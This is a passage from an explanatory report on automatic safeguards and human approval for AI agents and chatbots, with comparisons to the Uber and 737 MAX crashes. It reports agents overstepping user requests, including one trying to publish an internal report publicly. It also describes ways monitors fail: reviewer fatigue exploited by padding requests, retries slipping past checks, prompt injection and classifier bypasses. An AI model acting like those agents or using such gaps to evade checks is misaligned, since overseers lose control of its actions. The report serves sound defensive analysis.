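|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

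Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue may not explain all of that drop. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and testers who clicked without reading may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, since testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

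The experiment has several limits. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product. It also doesn't give the check's false alarm rate in these sessions, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

The prompts carried no specific warning, so the dangerous command looked like one more routine request. The experiment therefore compares an automatic detector with people who had no detector. It did not test how those people would respond to a rare warning that the command would delete the customer database.

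Anthropic's data from real use also favor auto mode, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also don't account for how often each kind of session was flagged.

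### Plainer prompts and more frequent problems

People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 everyday actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Plain-language prompts described each action.

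Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unwanted actions. This isn't directly comparable with the 13.6% figure, because the unwanted actions were milder and made up 39% of the total, and the session was too short to cause much fatigue. Still, the result suggests that people can catch a fair share of problems when they understand the request and problems are common.

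In a second group, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions, and participants saw prompts only for the other ten, which included all seven unwanted ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no more than the first group, even though 70% of their prompts concerned a real problem. The prompts had the same neutral wording as the first group's, so they didn't show that a model had flagged the action. Reducing the number of prompts may not help much if each one still looks routine.

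A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions until the assistant asked. They then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions it asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions. Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison with other groups less certain.

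### A model of a reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) used a simulation to study how many actions an agent should refer to a person. A language model, helped by fixed rules, gave each of 125 agent actions a risk score, and actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until the number of reviews reached a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer would have a 70% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 40th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

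| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangers missed at that share | Dangers missed if all actions are referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring every action was less safe in each case, because harmless actions used up attention needed for dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by making an agent generate harmless requests before the malicious one. With a capacity of 25 and a policy that referred 88% of routine actions, an attack that followed 50 harmless requests had a 40% chance of success.

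As Turan points out, the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session. If real users miss a similar share early on, asking them less often would not be enough. They would also need to know why a particular request deserves attention.

### Plans and commands

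Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. However, they may reject a safe plan because they want a different solution, and most commands may deserve approval. As with doctors who override alerts, we can't tell from these rates alone how many dangers people catch.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) helps to explain the difference. In July and August 2025, the researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from their own company, Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent at work and put their effort into planning beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards. One said that an agent that had gone off course wouldn't get back on track, so it was better to stop it and start again with a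 new prompt, which takes much more work than correcting a plan.

Plans also give people more information than approval prompts for individual commands. Those prompts mostly show the raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent designs. Users may reject plans more often because they understand them better, because they are asked at a better time, or both.

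This makes the plan a good place to ask for a person's judgement, but approving it can't replace checks on later actions. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent would do, which it may not be. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automatic check blocked this step, which a plan written beforehand would be unlikely to have mentioned.

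Developers may also be willing to look closely at a few serious requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Some 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Nearly half said they read requests carefully. These are self-reports, and Anthropic's experiment gives reason to doubt that this careful reading catches much.

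### A fast filter and a slower second look

The check in Claude Code reads text and does not use activations. In the March 2026 version, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, went ahead without a check, and so did edits inside the project folder, which the user could review and undo. Everything else, including shell commands, went through up to two stages:

1. A language model answered yes or no to whether the action should be blocked. Its instructions told it to block when in doubt, and it wrote out no reasoning.
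2. If the answer was yes, the model looked at the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and made the final decision.

Anthropic published these errors:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 real actions by staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

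Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage would flag 850, and the second would clear all but about 40 of those. The second stage also increases the number of misses, because it sees only the actions the first stage flagged. It can wrongly clear a dangerous one but can't catch any that the first stage let through. The 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

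In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content that its tools return. The agent therefore can't use explanations to get an action approved, and an attacker's instructions on a web page don't reach the check. But this also makes it harder for the check to predict what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't display. The paper's alternative,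 Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, shows a language model what changed, and undoes the changes if the model rejects them.

In tests with harmful code hidden inside ordinary tools, the harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35% with each of six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, but with an OpenAI model making the decisions, so its result doesn't measure the check that Anthropic's customers use. Caper can't undo effects outside the copy, such as a sent email, so it blocks network access.

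Anthropic has strengthened its check since March, partly by giving it more information about the project. In a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the check missed 7% of artificial attacks, down from 12%. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

### Why a block goes back to the agent

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. The agent usually finds another way or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops the program if no user is present.

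Blocks go back to the agent first because false alarms add up over a long session. If an agent takes 500 harmless actions that need checking and the false alarm rate is 0.4%, two will be blocked on average. The chance of at least one block is about 87% if false alarms are independent. If every block stopped the work, most such sessions would have to wait for a person. Instead, the agent usually has to retry only once after a false alarm. Three blocks in a row are unlikely to be independent false alarms. Either the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, or the check is blocking something the user wants, and the user can say which.

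Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get through, so they have to be limited. If the check missed each attempt independently with probability 17%, at least one of three attempts would get through with probability 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The true figure is probably lower, because a check that has blocked an action once is likely to block it again when the wording is similar. For the worst cases, such as sending secrets outside the company, Anthropic has since added blocks that the check is designed never to lift. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

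### A warning for the agent instead of the user

A separate safeguard screens web pages, files and command output for prompt injections, the hidden instructions that AgentDojo tests. Anthropic runs what it calls a probe on this content before the agent sees it, but does not say in either of its posts whether the probe reads activations. If the content looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the system adds a warning to the text the agent receives, telling it to distrust the content and keep to the user's request. The system does not ask the user to decide how to respond to the warning.

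It makes sense to send this warning to the agent because it is about to use the suspicious content and can ignore the planted instructions while continuing the task. A user would have to stop and read a web page that may be thousands of words long. The warning is also more specific than the predictions of failure that disrupted agents in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments, but Anthropic has not published a test of whether this makes it less disruptive.

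Those results also don't show how much the warning helps. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when Anthropic's latest models ran without these safeguards, which would be less than one success in 720 attempts. The attacks were too weak against these models to measure what the probe adds, and the test didn't separate the probe's effect from that of the text check.

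This kind of warning depends on the agent's cooperation. If an injection succeeds despite the warning, or if the agent is pursuing a harmful aim of its own, the text check can still block the resulting command.

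## Chatbot safeguards that act automatically: blocking, switching models and telling the user

A chatbot starts to answer within seconds, so nobody at the company can read a request first and decide whether the model should help. The safeguards have to act automatically, like the check on agent commands. Google and Anthropic have both published designs in which a probe scores every request or conversation, and a slower model that uses more compute checks only a small share of them.

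### Two thresholds for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues gave their cyberattack probe two thresholds instead of one. If s is the probe's score, τ₁ the lower threshold and τ₂ the upper one, the rule is:

- **s ≤ τ₁:** the request counts as harmless.
- **τ₁ < s < τ₂:** a language model reads the request and decides.
- **s ≥ τ₂:** the request counts as an attack.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.9. A request for a pasta recipe might score 0.02 and pass without a second check. A student's question about a famous data breach might score 0.4, and the language model would then decide whether to trigger the safeguard. A score of 0.97 would trigger the safeguard without a second check, so the upper threshold has to be high enough that scores above it are almost never false alarms.

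Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model, so nearly all the expense comes from the middle group of requests, which the probe passes to the language model. When the probe passed 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together made fewer errors than either alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a combination can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. That figure probably comes from a different pair of thresholds, since passing on 8% of requests should cost about a twelfth as much as sending Flash everything.

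Passing on still more requests made the results worse, because the language model isn't better than the probe at everything. Flash raised false alarms on 14% of legitimate security questions, compared with 7% for the probe, but it missed only 21% of deliberately disguised attacks, compared with 42% for the probe. The margins of error overlap for most settings, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the cost saving is large enough to be clear.

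The team tested this rule on stored prompts. They write that their findings "informed" the probes in the live Gemini service, but the live service may use different thresholds or pass on a different share of prompts.

### A probe and a second model that share the decision

Anthropic's design also monitors the answer as the model writes it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a safeguard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in four steps:

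1. A linear probe scores the activations at each token and keeps a running average.
2. If the average passes a threshold, the system sends the conversation to a separate classifier, a small language model trained for this task.
3. The system combines the two results: total = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. Both numbers are totals from before the sigmoid function, so they can be negative.
4. If the combined total is too high, the system refuses to continue.

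For example, suppose the limit for the combined total is 0 and the probe gives 2. If the classifier gives −4, the total is −0.7 and the answer continues. If the classifier gives −1, the total is 0.65 and the answer stops, although the classifier alone would have allowed it. In the Gemini design, the language model alone decides the uncertain cases.

Keeping the probe's result in the final decision helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 stored conversations from people trying to defeat the safeguards, the results of two text classifiers were more similar than those of the probe and the classifier. Combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attempts than either did alone.

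Training a probe to watch an unfinished answer raises a problem familiar from robot arms, because a conversation has a single label but may begin harmlessly and end in harm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token by how harmful the probe already considers it:

weight of token t = exp(z_t) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

Here z_t is the probe's total, averaged over the 16 tokens up to t. If three points in a harmful conversation have averages of −4, −2 and 3, their weights are about 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992. Training then concentrates on the third point and barely penalizes the probe for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalizes even one confident false alarm, which matters because a single alarm is enough to cut off the rest of the answer.

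### What a false alarm costs at the first stage

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a safeguard's decisions don't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

People reviewing those 55,000 exchanges at one a minute would need more than 900 hours. In this layout, a false alarm from the probe uses only a little computing time, and the user may never notice the second check. The developer can therefore set the probe's threshold low enough to catch most dangerous cases, even if nearly everything it passes on is harmless. This suits current probes, which are better at ranking cases than at separating dangerous ones from harmless ones at a strict threshold.

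As in Claude Code's two-stage check, a case missed at the first stage never reaches the second, so the probe's detection rate matters more than its precision. If the probe sends 95% of dangerous conversations to the second stage, and that stage stops 90% of them, the system stops about 86%. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat Anthropic's system. They found one serious weakness, but none found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

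The probe's main contribution was to reduce the computing needed. The version with the probe used about an eighth as much computing as an earlier two-stage version, in which a small language model did the first check. The earlier version flagged 0.036% of traffic, slightly less than the version with the probe.

The 0.05% refusal rate includes any justified refusals, so it isn't a false alarm rate. Most refusals could still be mistaken, because real attempts to get help with a weapon are rare. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt, at most 10 of the 500 refusals in a million exchanges could be correct.

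### Switching to a weaker model instead of refusing

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that usually passed flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. When the safeguards detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities into another model, Claude Opus 4.8 answered and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls these safeguards classifiers and describes them as smaller AI systems. Its help pages and its posts about later changes to the safeguards don't mention probes. Fable 5 is therefore evidence about how people respond to automatic action, whatever detector triggers it.

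Switching models makes a false alarm less harmful. Someone who asks what a blood test result means still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which may be just as good. This let Anthropic make the classifiers very broad. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. A request near the boundary might be a disguised attack, and with a wide margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous.

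That margin caused problems mainly for people in certain professions. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. But the classifiers caught almost all biology questions, so the new model was hardly available to biologists. An average over all users would not show this, much as the overall false alarm rate in Gao's agent test did not show the higher rate on Slack tasks.

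### The safeguard that users couldn't see

One safeguard that worked differently covered requests for help building advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might lack comparable protections.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage from the system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with a model. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards would make Fable 5's answers less effective, for instance by changing the user's prompt, altering the model's activations as it ran, or applying a small amount of extra training. Fable 5 would not switch to another model, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

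Researchers and developers protested at once. According to Fortune (2026), critics felt a tool should either do what a user asks or tell them it won't. Within two days Anthropic apologised and announced that these requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8 like the others.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's defence of the hidden version, which rests on a real trade-off. People can test a visible safeguard for weaknesses because the notices show them whether each request got through. It therefore has to withstand many attempts, and making it that robust takes time. A hidden safeguard gives no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it at a narrower set of requests, with very few false alarms, and release the model sooner.

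But hiding the safeguard also hid its mistakes. Suppose Fable 5 gave an engineer poor code after a false alarm. The engineer might spend days looking for a bug, or conclude that a sound idea didn't work, and would have no reason to report the false alarm. Anthropic would then not receive complaints that could have shown whether false alarms were as rare as it believed.

The secrecy also affected people whose requests never triggered the safeguard. Anyone doing related work who got a weak answer from Fable 5 could wonder whether the problem was too hard for the model or the safeguard had limited the answer. A well-funded competitor might have noticed the difference by comparing Fable 5's answers with those of other models, but users with the least time and money for such checks were probably the least able to discover the safeguard.

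The case for telling users is therefore stronger, at least when the system keeps answering. Users can recognize a refusal even without an explanation, but they could easily mistake a deliberately weakened answer for an ordinary one. If a robot arm slowed down after a probe alarm without notifying its operator, the operator would be similarly confused and might start looking for a fault in the motor.

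Making the restriction visible may have made it less precise. The revised passage in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) no longer gives the 0.03% estimate. It states that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research, and that Anthropic put robustness and coverage first and would work on precision after the launch. Anthropic kept the restriction, although Willison would have preferred it to drop it.

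### What users see after a switch

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, explains what now happens in the apps. The response to a developer's program is different because it has to include a reason the program can process.

| Where the request came from | What happens | What the user or developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| App, automatic switching on (the default) | An Opus model answers | A notice of the switch, and a label on the answer naming the model |
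| App, automatic switching off | The conversation pauses | A choice between editing the message and sending it to a weaker model |
| Developer's program, no replacement model chosen | The system blocks the request | A refusal with a category, such as "cyber" |
| Developer's program, replacement model chosen | That model answers | A record of the switch in the response |

The label is useful because the conversation stays with the Opus model after a switch, and a user who missed the notice might not realize they were still using the weaker model. The user can switch back to Fable 5 at any time, but the original request remains in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it first.

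The setting "Switch models when a message is flagged" lets users choose whether the chat switches models automatically or pauses. A person who wants a quick answer will probably leave it on. A researcher comparing models may prefer a pause, since an answer from the wrong model would spoil the comparison. The safeguard stops Fable 5 from answering in either case, so an attacker can't use the setting to get around the block.

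Users can't always tell from the notice what to change. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a paragraph deep in an attached document can cause a switch that seems unrelated to the question. More detail would help an honest user find that paragraph, but it would also show an attacker exactly what to remove. A reasonable compromise is to tell users that the model has changed without identifying the words responsible.

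Users can report a mistaken block through "Send feedback", and Anthropic uses the reports to narrow the classifiers. Anthropic still charges for a request, even one blocked by mistake, if a biology classifier stops it before the model has written anything. The charge is meant to make organised attacks on the safeguards more expensive. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests stopped at that point. It explains that the categories it charges for had the lowest false alarm rates as of September 2026.

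Anthropic has since added similar safeguards to the Opus models. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5, describes the same notice, label and setting. But when a user asks the model to reveal its internal reasoning, the system blocks the request without offering another model, presumably because a weaker model's answer would also reveal something worth protecting.

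### Wider for code, narrower for biology

Anthropic has made these classifiers stricter at some times and looser at others. In June, researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic found that much weaker models could produce the same results, but it still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

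Five weeks later Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in testing across Anthropic's products. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training examples from the rules, and retrained the classifier.

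Most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now reach Fable 5, and doctors and nurses can get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still trigger a switch to another model, which is now Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% reduction counts all switches, so it doesn't directly measure the change in the false alarm rate, nor does it measure how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and research with both good and bad uses, but the announcement gives no detection rate. A company could cut switches by 85% just by raising the classifier's threshold. Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to the classifier distinguishing similar requests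 better. This is plausible given the new training examples, but outsiders would need both the false alarm rate and the miss rate to confirm it.

Later models have kept a cautious setting for cybersecurity. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable in that field, but also reduced false alarms to below their level at Fable 5's launch.

### Where people still make decisions

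People have no part in the decision to switch models during a conversation, but they can later review what the safeguards flag. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it introduced six probes for cybersecurity. According to Cyber Security News, these measure activations while the model writes, to detect possible misuse at scale. Anthropic said its response might include blocking traffic in real time. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) quotes the company's warning that this would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work".

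That friction is hard to avoid if a probe blocks based on one answer, because someone defending a network and someone attacking it may ask the same question about the same flaw. A reviewer who receives the probe's flag instead can look at a series of conversations and may see that one account is testing its own company's server while another is working through a list of strangers' addresses. The review may come too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but it can lead to a better decision about the account.

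Anthropic stores all traffic to Fable 5 and models of similar or greater capability for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false alarms. It logs every time a person looks at the stored data. On 30 June 2026 it announced that it was creating a team to monitor the main channels around the clock for reports of bypasses. The team's workload depends on the number of people who report a problem, which should be far smaller than the number of requests the classifiers flag.

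Users who keep running into the cybersecurity safeguards for legitimate reasons can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes some restrictions on Opus models. A similar programme serves life science organisations. Applicants can explain who they are and why they need access, which a score doesn't show. Each applicant also needs only one decision, whereas reviewing individual requests would require thousands of decisions. The exemption doesn't automatically cover every new model. Opus 5.5 isn't currently part of the cybersecurity programme, so verified defenders who need fewer restrictions have to use an older model.

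## Automatic action in two accidents: Uber's test car and the Boeing 737 MAX

When a chatbot safeguard acts by mistake, the user usually gets a refusal or a weaker answer. In a car or an aircraft, a mistaken action or a failure to act can kill people. In 2018, the software of an Uber test car detected a woman crossing the road but did not brake for her. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Neither system used a probe, and Boeing's was a handling aid rather than a safety stop, but both acted automatically, as an interlock does.

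### What the Uber car detected

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this record:

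| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
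| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | The operator turns the wheel, which switches the system off |

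The sensors tracked a real object from the start, but the software never classified it as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed the classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could no longer calculate where the object was heading. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's test-car operators routinely encountered them.

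A correct prediction even 2.6 seconds before impact would have let the car stop in time. The car was then about 50 metres away and needed roughly 42 metres to stop within Uber's own braking limits.

### How Uber's protection against false alarms removed the warning too

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required braking beyond these limits, the software treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator could take over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

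When the delay ended, the car braked if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It didn't brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

In Tempe, the delay used up one of the last 1.2 seconds, and the second rule then ruled out hard braking. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how much each limit mattered:

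| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking within Uber's limits | 35 mph |
| The same maximum braking, but building up four times as fast | 23 mph |

Removing only the delay would have helped little, because the braking built up too slowly to have much effect in 1.2 seconds. In the last row, the car would have hit the woman with about a third of the energy. The Volvo could also brake harder than Uber's software allowed, at about 9 m/s² on that road, according to the police.

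Uber's software delayed the alert as well as the brakes. Uber had reason to be cautious about sudden braking, which could cause another crash, but a false alert is much less dangerous. The alert could have had a lower threshold than the brakes and sounded while the software was still checking the hazard. Uber would still have had to test that threshold to avoid alarm fatigue.

Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late. Earlier in the trip, the operator took control three seconds after the system warned her that it was switching itself off. That was a single, less urgent case, but it suggests that a useful warning had to come while the software was still switching its classification between "vehicle" and "other".

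The car's original safety system might have done better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its standard equipment would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but in a British research group's track test, the car also avoided a dummy or slowed down greatly. Uber had switched this equipment off during automated driving because its radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands from the two systems.

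This left the operator as the main protection. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But it also blamed Uber for poor oversight and for doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that often follows when a machine usually works. The operator had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

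Uber later removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, and let braking build up four times as fast. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. Volvo's system also stays on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at 25 mph or less, which gives the software more time to check a hazard. The result therefore doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph.

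### How one sensor pushed the 737 MAX's nose down

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains that these engines can make the pilot's control column feel lighter than the rules allow when the aircraft is close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

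MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It activated when the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, passed a threshold. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only the one connected to the active flight control computer.

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. It read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. Each MCAS activation could tilt the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but this also reset MCAS. If the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS activated again from the stabilizer's new position.

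Boeing assumed that pilots would fully undo each stabilizer movement MCAS made. Suppose the stabilizer starts at 6 on the cockpit scale, where lower numbers push the nose further down. If MCAS lowers the setting by 2.5 each time and the pilot raises it by 1.5, the stabilizer is at 3 after three rounds. No single activation is very large, but together they can push the nose down with more force than the pilot can counter by pulling on the column.

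On flight 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, the captain kept control by repeatedly raising the nose with the switches. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The next activation lasted eight seconds and moved the stabilizer from 5.4 to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. After further activations, the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

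### Many alerts, but none that identified the fault

The Lion Air crew received several warnings that all came from the same faulty sensor, but the displays did not show that they had a common cause. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally means that a stall is near. Within about 40 seconds, the displays showed that the airspeed readings on the two sides disagreed, and then that the altitude readings did too. Later, a light came on to indicate a fault in the system that sets the force on the control column.

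The captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist. The first officer took more than a minute to find it and began reading it ten seconds before the long series of MCAS activations. The crew had earlier extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from activating, but then retracted them. They couldn't have known why this mattered, because their manuals and training didn't mention MCAS.

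One alert, AOA DISAGREE, would have pointed to the sensors. It was meant to appear on every 737 MAX when the two sensors' angle-of-attack readings differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. By mistake, the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge. About 20% of airlines had chosen the gauge, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it didn't affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020.

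It is unclear how much the missing alert would have helped. Its checklist listed possible airspeed and altitude errors but no action for pilots to take, so the alert would not count as an alarm under the refinery standards. KNKT still concluded that the lack of the alert made the situation harder for the crew to understand. The alert would have been more useful if it had also displayed "MCAS is using the left sensor."

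### Why the pilots could not be the backup

Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* reports that the test moved the stabilizer but left out the shaking column and the airspeed and altitude alerts that a faulty sensor would also cause. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it immediately. This was much easier in the simulator, where nothing else was going wrong, than on the real flights.

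Pilots could override MCAS with two cutout switches between the seats, which disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had used them on the same aircraft, with the same faulty sensor, and landed safely. After the crash, the FAA took this as evidence that an average crew could handle the fault. On 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to update the flight manual with instructions on using the switches.

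Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had the same kind of failure. Its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them after the second MCAS activation, but by then the stabilizer was already pushing the nose down. The switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric control the pilots needed to bring the stabilizer back, so they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest that they later switched the motor back on, and MCAS activated once more. All 157 people on board died.

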